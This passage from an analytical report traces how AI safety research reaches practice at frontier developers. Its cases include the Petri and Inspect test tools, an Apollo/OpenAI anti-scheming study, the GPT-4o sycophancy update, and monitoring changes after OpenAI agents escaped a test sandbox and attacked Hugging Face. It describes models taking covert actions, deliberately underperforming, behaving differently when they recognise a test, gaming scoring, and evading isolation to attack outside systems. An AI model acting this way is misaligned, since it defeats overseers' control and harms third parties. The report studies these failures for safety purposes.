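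But OpenAI knew of the idea before it hired them. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, notes that leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also co-wrote the position paper. So OpenAI already had senior supporters of the idea, and the new employees added labour and persistence.

They also brought in ideas from outside. In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason at length without writing the steps down. Balesni posted a link in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at the company had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. An outsider could have emailed the same proposal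 to Pachocki, but would have found it much harder to keep the discussion going for weeks.

OpenAI's research leaders later agreed in principle that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI had recently changed its architecture to let models think for longer before writing each token of their reasoning, which may make that reasoning less informative. Pachocki called an earlier press report about such a technique "confused", though he too worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The advocates could be heard by the people who design OpenAI's models, but they couldn't make the decision for them.

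### Fellowships as a route into companies

Training programmes let companies work with researchers before hiring them. MATS pairs people who are new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, last updated in January 2025, lists mentoring through MATS among the ways Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported outside researchers. Anthropic began piloting its own Fellows Program in December 2024 and invited applications for a 2026 programme a year later.

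The number of programme alumni hired by frontier developers is a poor measure of how much research those developers adopt. Suppose 100 people finish a programme and 30 join a frontier developer. If 20 of them do new research, eight build tests and two work on production safeguards, the programme has a 30% placement rate but has supplied only two people who put safeguards into use. Some of the 30 would probably have been hired without the programme. A participant can also influence a company without joining it, by developing a method that its employees use.

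Tracing which methods developers adopt would tell us more about transfer than counting the researchers they hire. Inoculation prompting, which came partly from Anthropic's research programmes, is one method that was adopted, but few methods are as easy to adopt. It would be more useful to know how many of a programme's other projects a developer tried, and why it dropped them.

### What does hiring cost?

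Hiring takes people away from the organisations that check developers' work. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025. Their knowledge probably did more to change OpenAI's practice from inside than it would have from outside, but Apollo and the Institute could no longer draw on it.

Researchers have had a good technical reason to accept such jobs. In early 2025, according to *AI labs can boost external safety research*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let almost no outsiders retrain their frontier models or see their internals, although OpenAI offered some retraining. Access has since improved for a few organisations. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR staff "employee-like access", but allowed its own employees to withhold information about model architectures.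 A researcher who wants to study how a new architecture affects monitoring may therefore still have to join the company, and then may not be free to publish the results.

Employment can also narrow what researchers choose to study. Researchers get data, computing power and interested colleagues when they work on a problem that matters to their company's next model, but not when they work on one that no current product has. But company researchers sometimes share their results. Kramár and colleagues repeated some of their probe experiments with open models and public data so that others could build on them.

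Adoption is fragile when it relies on a few employees. OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the start of October 2026. They say the company told Korbak he was fired for how he communicated with METR, Balesni for speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang for accessing an executive's email. They deny leaking confidential information, and Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

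OpenAI disputes this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say the three violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach went beyond what the three had described in their letter. They also say the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The statement doesn't specify the further breach, so outsiders can't judge whether it justified the dismissals.

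Whichever account is right, OpenAI lost people who were doing a lot of its safety work. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes an observer who named three major recent safety developments at OpenAI: the petition to slow AI development, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the effort to agree a monitorability standard between companies. At least one of the dismissed researchers had been central to each. The observer sympathised with the researchers, but the researchers' letter and the press reports describe the same roles.

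Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. Six weeks later, METR was one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, though with a narrower task than it had proposed. The damage to informal contacts may last longer. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations, and Greenblatt's proposal had reached OpenAI's leaders through this kind of contact.

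The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team had mixed effects too, since OpenAI lost inside advocates for safety research and a competitor gained one. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power, while OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, links several departures of OpenAI's safety staff to disputes over safety and commercial priorities. Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic published new work on training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, a problem the Superalignment team had studied.

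Robinson resigned soon after the October dismissals, and Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* notes that OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had left earlier. OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. At Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned on 9 September over the risk of human extinction, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

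### What can outsiders do without being hired?

Outside researchers have several other ways to reach developers, and each has at least one encouraging example.

| Route | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a design that company researchers can rebuild | McKenzie and colleagues' highest-average probe | Google's researchers made it part of their selected design |
| Write with company staff | The 2025 position paper on chain of thought | Leaders at four developers put their names to it |
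| Join a fellowship | Inoculation prompting | Anthropic used it to train Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Investigate an incident | METR and Redwood Research's work on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI extended its monitoring |
| Apply public pressure | Criticism after the attack and Coxon's resignation | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators |

The examples of investigation and public pressure are weaker evidence than the others, because an attack by its own agents gave OpenAI reason enough to improve its monitoring. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it, partly because companies fear that their staff will decide they work for the bad guys. If so, outside criticism works best when employees already agree with it. Wang estimated that the 1,386 people who signed the petition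 to slow AI development were 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers, so critics have a sizeable audience there. But probably few of the signatories could install a safeguard.

### Could AI agents do the integration work?

If the obstacle is a shortage of engineers' time, AI agents that write code and run experiments might reduce it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its agents, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results, had outperformed human researchers on the problem of supervising a strong model with a weaker one. It concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical. A month earlier it had presented A3, an agent that corrects a model's safety failures through further training with little human help. A3 is closer to integration because a developer could apply it to faults in its own model.

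Google's experience shows how much human work can remain when part of the research is automated. Kramár and colleagues searched for better probes using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It generated about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in error between the team's starting design and the best performance they thought possible. It also rediscovered an approach much like one the team had invented.

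The researchers first had to build a scoring system that AlphaEvolve couldn't exploit. When they used AlphaEvolve to write attacks on their own defences, it sometimes wrote prompts long enough to crash the servers, because the scoring system counted a missing reply as a successful attack. They fixed this fault but found that such surprises were common. They recommend starting with small runs and checking the results on measures that the system isn't trying to improve before starting larger runs.

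Automation works best on tasks where success can be measured. That includes some integration work, such as making a probe faster without losing accuracy, but not deciding how many false refusals customers will tolerate or persuading another team to accept a delay. Automated researchers could widen the gap between research and practice if they produce new methods faster than a company's engineers can assess and install them.

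A developer would also have to trust the agents with its safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic found that models could deliberately underperform on machine learning experiments without simple monitors detecting it, and in June 2026 it was still developing ways to test defences against sabotage of alignment research. Until such defences are reliable, engineers will have to review the agents' work on safeguards closely, which will use up some of the time the agents save.

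## Do shared tools and joint tests carry research into practice?

A safety test needs much less integration work than a safeguard or a training method. Running it doesn't change the model, so the developer doesn't have to repeat its other checks, and a badly designed test can't make the product worse. Outsiders can often run it through the interface customers use. It also produces a number, such as the share of conversations in which the model lied, which the developer can publish in a system card.

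Suppose a university group has developed a test for deception and a training method that reduces it. A developer could run the test on its newest model this week and stop using the test next month. To try the training method, the developer would have to train a separate version of the model and then check what else the training had changed.

### Inspect and Petri

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for testing language models, in May 2024. According to the *Inspect* documentation, a test has three parts: a dataset of prompts with correct answers or marking guidance, solvers that determine how the model handles each prompt, and a scorer that marks the result.

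One example tests whether a model can keep track of what people know. In one of its stories, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model must say where she will look for it. The solvers prompt the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its answer. A language model then compares the result with the correct answer, "pantry". The user gets an overall score and a log of every question, and can run the same test on another company's model by changing the model's name in the command.

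Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, tests behaviour that is hard to capture in a fixed question. The user writes "seed instructions" that describe a scenario in ordinary English (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025). In one scenario, a partner at a wealth management firm asks an AI adviser for recommendations, and a file shows that tomorrow's update will make the AI favour high-risk investments for every client.

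An auditor model then plays the partner, invents the files and tools that the scenario needs, and talks to the model under test. If that model refuses, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge model scores each conversation on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, and the researcher reads the ones that look most worrying.

The first release came with 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, producing 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. Anthropic used several judges to limit bias, and found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family.

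Petri's scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging one model by itself. If a model deceived the user in all five scenarios that tempted it to, and in none of the other 106, its average deception rate would be only 4.5%.

Tests like these also need regular maintenance, because newer models are better at recognising them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make tests harder to recognise. An add-on to the third version of Petri runs tests with the instructions and software that the model has in real use.

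### Which developers use these tools?

Petri has become a standard test at Anthropic, which has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It runs on Inspect, the British government's software, so Anthropic presumably relies on that too. Petri came out of Anthropic's Fellows Program, so it had supporters inside the company from the start.

OpenAI's documented use of Petri is indirect. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra with its own version of Petri, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the findings. OpenAI also has auditor agents that change a scenario in response to the model's behavior, much as Petri's auditor can, but OpenAI doesn't mention Petri when describing them.

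The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* lists Apollo Research, METR and other governments among the users of Inspect, but no frontier developer. Apollo dropped its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. Inspect therefore seems to reach frontier models mainly through outside testers.

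A developer may hesitate to publish scores from a tool that a competitor controls. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit founded by Inspect's creator, partly so that other companies will see the results as neutral.

A tool can be popular among researchers without being used in production. Many interpretability researchers use TransformerLens, a free library that Neel Nanda created for reading and altering the internal activity of open models. No frontier developer appears to have documented using it in production, although Nanda now works at Google DeepMind. Frontier developers run their models on their own software, so their engineers would probably have to build their own version of the library.

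### The Apollo and OpenAI study of covert behaviour

In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a study that produced both tests and a training method, which makes it possible to compare what happened to each. The study concerned scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. Current models rarely do this in a sustained way, so the researchers measured a simpler behavior, covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Apollo led the testing and built the training tasks, while OpenAI did most of the training.

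They started with the versions of o3 and o4-mini that customers were already using. Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, describes the training:

1. The researchers gave the model a short set of rules, beginning with a ban on covert actions, and tasks that it could complete only by secretly breaking a rule.
2. They kept the attempts in which the model behaved well and cited the rules in its reasoning. They then trained it to reproduce these attempts without seeing the rules.
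3. They used reinforcement learning on similar tasks, rewarding the model only for its actions and not for its reasoning.

A model could do well on these tasks by refusing everything, so the researchers added similar tasks that it could complete honestly. They then tested both models on 26 evaluations, covering behaviour absent from the training tasks, such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance.

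| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |
| o3 mentions that it is being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini mentions that it is being tested | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The rates of covert action are conservative because they include only cases where people who read the model's reasoning found a clear intention to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser definition would roughly double the rates.

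Test awareness also increased, so some of the apparent improvement may come from models behaving well because they recognise a test. When the researchers removed o3's remarks about being tested from its reasoning and let it continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into other reasoning, the rate fell from 24% to 18%. Hobbhahn thinks test awareness very probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

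Deception in realistic conversations fell by about 55%, while covert actions in the main tests fell by about 97%. OpenAI measured the two differently and doesn't fully understand the gap, but people who use a model would care more about the smaller improvement.

The training held up fairly well after later changes to the model. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose only from 0.3% to 0.8% after further training in skills such as coding. According to Hobbhahn, this further training used more than 100 times the compute of the anti-scheming training. This is some evidence that later rounds of post-training don't quickly undo a safety method, although the model also cited the rules less often.

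### What happened to the tests and the training method?

There is no good public evidence that OpenAI used this anti-scheming training in a released model. In December 2025, OpenAI described its safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The Astra system card describes teaching the model to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for its models, by working through many varied examples. That resembles the study's method, but the description doesn't mention the anti-scheming rules or tasks.

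OpenAI had good reason to advertise such training, so its silence is moderate evidence that it didn't adopt the method as studied. It could still have used parts of the method under another name, especially since it developed the underlying technique, deliberative alignment.

OpenAI may also have had a good technical reason to leave it out. Apollo concluded that the method was "not sufficient for future models", so the problem is at least as much a need for better methods as a failure to adopt existing ones.

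The tests reached practice almost immediately. OpenAI published updated results in GPT-5's system card and included the scheming tests in a pilot in which it and Anthropic assessed each other's models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 system cards with entries on Apollo's work between August 2024 and July 2026, including 12 from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Meta. Apollo changed its tests over that period, so companies were returning to Apollo rather than reusing one fixed set of tests.

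### How government testers helped to fix OpenAI's products

Joint testing can also change a product directly. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began examining the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of receiving CAISI's report.

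From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The testers looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met roughly every week, and the testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further.

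The institute had much more access than a customer would. OpenAI let it examine unreleased safeguards and read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The company also stopped its automatic system from banning the testers' accounts. Outside researchers without these arrangements would have found fewer weaknesses and might have lost their accounts while looking.

According to OpenAI, the institute thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger. The institute's statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms the collaboration and the access. NIST reports in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that the work led to concrete improvements. But CAISI is part of NIST, and everyone involved had an interest in describing the partnership as a success. None published a measurement that would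 let outsiders check how much safer the products became.

These findings were also unusually easy to act on. Most of the changes OpenAI describes affected software, enforcement or classifiers, not the main model. Software companies already have staff who deal with security reports, and a specific weakness gives them something definite to fix.

### Does a bad result stop a release?

A bad result about the main model's behaviour is harder to act on, because the remedy may be more training or a delayed launch. Before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, though no real systems were within reach. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this happened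 in 2 of 500 runs.

OpenAI published these findings and released the model anyway, though it had some reasons for confidence. In its own tests, Astra stayed within restrictions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI added monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. Astra also often suspected that the exercises were simulated, so it might have behaved differently with real targets.

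But the institute pointed out that, in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their task. When OpenAI published the system card, the institute was still running experiments to find out how much this suspicion affected Astra, so OpenAI released the model before anyone knew how serious the result was. The finding may have influenced OpenAI's safeguards, but the company doesn't describe any change it made in response.

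An inconclusive test may not stop a release either. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. In one task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples mentioned being tested, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. In February 2026, Apollo had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month.

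Test results seem to have more influence inside companies, though outsiders can't easily check how much. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has required alignment tests that can block its staff from using a new model of Astra's class. It also uses signs of misbehaviour during reinforcement learning to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run.

A test can block a release only if the company has decided what result would be unacceptable. Many published results only compare a new model with the last one. In deliberately difficult workplace tests with the default user instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 7.4% of the time and Astra 4.3%. Astra is clearly better, but the comparison doesn't show whether 4.3% is low enough for an agent that can spend its user's money.

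## Do accidents bring unused methods into use?

A company may decide what result is unacceptable only after something has gone wrong in public. If so, managers could become willing to fund a known method after an accident, even if years of publications had not convinced them they needed it. Two accidents at OpenAI are documented well enough to test this idea. In 2025 the company released a model that flattered its users, and in 2026 its agents broke into another company.

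### The GPT-4o update of 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. Researchers measured it in papers published in 2022 and 2023. By 2024 there were ready-made benchmarks for it, including one that Ren and colleagues examined. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for its models, explicitly discouraged it.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked new versions of its ChatGPT models. Staff ran fixed tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, experts talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. Staff had discussed the risk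 of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o. Its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

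OpenAI then said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression and users liked the model. Other planned changes included an early trial for volunteers, more weight on users' long-term satisfaction, and a published list of known limitations with each update.

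The promise to block launches probably matters more than the new tests. Some of OpenAI's experts had warned that the model "felt" slightly off, and the company launched it anyway because users in the trial liked it. OpenAI could have dismissed a bad sycophancy score for the same reason.

The missing test was an adoption problem rather than a cost problem, since a few hundred extra questions are cheap to run. The accident seems to have at least partly solved it. But OpenAI published its account a week after the launch, while still making the changes, so the account is better evidence of what the company intended than of what it did later.

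### The Hugging Face attack of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how to fool the test's scoring. About 700 agents took part, coordinating through a message board they had set up without permission. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI already had a method for noticing this kind of behaviour, chain-of-thought monitoring, which it used in many of its largest reinforcement learning runs and for most of its staff's use of coding agents. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors did not run on the tests that led to the attack. The company had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. It had also left out of the tests protections that customers' agents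 normally have. In a test it built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding infrastructure.

OpenAI had earlier warnings too. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents using the board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

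After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The system pages staff about the most serious alarms from its activation classifiers and automated investigators, and staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By 18 November, monitoring covered every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

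OpenAI also stopped giving models access to the live internet during frontier training. Its agents instead practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It has introduced safety cases, and it is expanding training that rewards a model for stopping or asking for clarification when a task is impossible. Most of the discussion on the message board came from agents stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

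OpenAI again failed to isolate a model in September, when a research model exploited a configuration mistake and briefly reached the internet. This time the monitors quickly flagged it, and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In July, OpenAI had needed about a week to discover what its agents were doing, though the two incidents were too different for a strict comparison.

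### What OpenAI was willing to pay

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computing power spent on running those models. The overhead for the whole company is smaller:

overall overhead = 20% × share of inference compute that is monitored

If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its inference, the overall compute overhead would be 5%, and if it monitored three quarters, 15%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share it monitors, and that OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI's Mark Chen gave a broader figure in September, saying the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources out of training (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising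 an interview in MIT Technology Review).

The 20% that OpenAI accepted for its internal work is close to the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic had considered that overhead a serious drawback in a product and later cut it to about 1%.

The attack may have made OpenAI willing to accept a higher overhead, but the two companies' overheads are not fully comparable. Anthropic's classifiers ran on customers' conversations, where they affected prices and blocked harmless questions. OpenAI's monitors run mainly on its own research, where a false alarm takes up an employee's time but doesn't annoy a customer. Agents that work for hours may also need more expensive checks than a chatbot's answers.

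The delays may have been harder to accept than the compute. OpenAI gives no total for the delays, but it says the work came at "great cost" and delayed its frontier research.

| When | What OpenAI stopped or held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| July | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | It restored the work piece by piece over several weeks |
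| By mid-August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| September | Training of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Autumn | GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November |

The reasons OpenAI gives for slowing down include both the attack and the company's conclusion on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its frontier safety framework. Some of the reforms might have followed from Astra's test results even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face.

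### Could existing methods have prevented these accidents?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Casper and colleagues, states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. More than 100 people from AI developers, governments, universities and civil society contributed to it. The document followed a conference in May 2026, so this claim is probably not a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, which makes the attack a useful test of the claim.

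The GPT-4o episode fits the statement well. Tests for sycophancy already existed, and OpenAI could have run them before the launch. It would also have had to act on the result, but acting on it required no new research.

The Hugging Face attack is a less clear example of an accident bringing an unused method into use. OpenAI's monitors gave an early warning when it replayed the attack, but it had improved those monitors since the attack. The alarm in June had also reached staff, and they let the test continue. An earlier alarm in July would have helped only if the people who received it had understood it and been willing to stop the work. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run.

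Isolating the agents was partly an unsolved technical problem. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents escaped by combining weaknesses that nobody had known about. Even after OpenAI rebuilt its systems, agents it told to look for weaknesses found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them. But cutting a whole research cluster off from the internet is an old precaution, and OpenAI could have taken it before July if it had been willing to pay for the engineering work and accept the delay.

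Another OpenAI case counts against the statement. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model built for long tasks failed during a staff trial in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and wrote new tests based on the failures rather than adopting ones it had neglected. A company has an interest in calling its failures "novel", because that makes them sound harder to foresee, but a model working for much longer than its predecessors would plausibly fail in new ways.

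In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI mainly extended methods it already used. Before July, it regularly applied chain-of-thought monitoring to frontier training, which meets this report's definition of adoption. A developer can therefore adopt a method and still not use it in the place where an accident happens.

### When a failure changes little

These two cases can't show how often accidents lead to reform, because they are well known partly for the changes that followed. A fair estimate would also have to include accidents after which companies changed nothing, which outsiders are less likely to hear about.

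According to OpenAI's own record, agents were already communicating without permission and reaching the internet in May and June, and the company's response did not stop them. Broad reform came only after the agents had harmed another company and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The later events were also more serious than the earlier ones, so publicity may not have been the deciding factor in the reform.

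Companies can also respond differently to similar accidents. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, just before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic at first said its safeguards were good enough to continue without slowing down.

Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the warnings in May and June. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critic complains that OpenAI's technical report includes none of its employees' reasoning. This is a serious gap, because the reasoning of the staff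 who let the test continue in June would show whether they lacked information, authority or concern. OpenAI has also been slow to disclose some incidents. According to *Media Monitor*, the Australian government said the company took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system.

The reforms may also fade. They are only a few months old, and The Next Web reports that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom told Axios that how long they last will depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify more access, but it has not said what those safeguards would be. The company's monitoring rules may already have loosened slightly. In August they covered all tool-using training and tests for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Tribune's account from late October,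 they cover all training and tests only for models as capable as Astra, and "most workloads" for somewhat weaker ones. The change could be a difference in wording, since the October rules also cover work without tools.

Relying on accidents is most dangerous when the first one could be catastrophic. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, and Hugging Face could repair its servers, but nobody could undo the release of an engineered virus. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and smaller failures may well precede a disaster, but the warnings in May and June show that staff can see such failures without understanding what they mean. A company may also prepare for a repeat of the last accident and then face a different one, a risk OpenAI acknowledges.

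Developers don't always wait for an accident before adopting a safety method. Anthropic and OpenAI both built classifiers to screen conversations for help with biological weapons, though no known attack had prompted them to.

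## Can law and standards force methods into use?

An accident such as the Hugging Face attack mainly changes how the company that caused it behaves, whereas a law can bind every developer. This matters most for safeguards that users dislike, because no company then loses customers to a rival that leaves the safeguard out. But rules differ in how much they make developers change.

| What the rule requires | Example | What a developer has to do |
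|---|---|---|
| A particular method | A hypothetical duty to use one named watermark | Install it, even if a better one appears later |
| An outcome | The EU's duty to make AI-generated content detectable | Find or invent a method that achieves this |
| A process | A duty to define levels of risk and test models against them | Run some tests, though not necessarily good ones |
| Disclosure | The EU's duty to publish a summary of training content | Publish the summary, without changing anything else |

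Rules that require an outcome probably have the best chance of moving research into practice, as long as a workable method exists and somebody can check the result. A disclosure rule works only indirectly, by letting customers, journalists and regulators compare companies. Text watermarking is a good test of these claims because, before a law required the outcome, one company used it and another held it back.

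### How a text watermark works

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one. Often several would do equally well, such as "big" and "large". A watermark uses a secret key to generate random-looking numbers that influence the choice, as Desmarais explains in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*. In a simple version, the key selects a different half of the vocabulary at each step, and the model becomes slightly more likely to pick a token from that half. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the same key can count the favoured tokens.

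Short texts don't give the detector enough evidence. Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured tokens. If marked text contains 60%, a passage of 200 tokens has about 120 of them instead of 100, and only about 0.3% of unmarked passages would have at least that many by chance. A marked passage of 50 tokens has about 30 instead of 25, and 10% of unmarked passages would have at least that many.

### OpenAI held its watermark back

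OpenAI had a working watermark long before any law required one. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company could reliably detect essays written with ChatGPT. The tool had been ready for about a year, and staff had argued about it for roughly two years. A person quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

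People worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one in a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, according to a software developer's blog summary of the article (Willison, 2024). But The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reports that some users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark, and that staff worried about the effect on the business.

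OpenAI replied that it was still considering the method while it researched alternatives. Language Log took the company's statement to mean that people could get around the watermark fairly easily. Both reasons may have been real, and the available reports don't show which mattered more.

Google, by contrast, has used its own watermark, SynthID, on text from Gemini since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. It also released the text version as open-source software (InfoQ, 2026). Google's experience is good evidence that a large chatbot can carry a watermark with tolerable drawbacks, so those drawbacks alone can't explain OpenAI's delay.

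### What the EU's marking duty changed

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that provide generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to the audio, images, video and text those systems produce. After this year's amendments, systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from launch, and older systems had until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). A company that ignores the duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security reports in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

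The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announces a voluntary code with practical steps for complying. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. The table compares what they did about text before and after the duty began.

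| Developer | Before August 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
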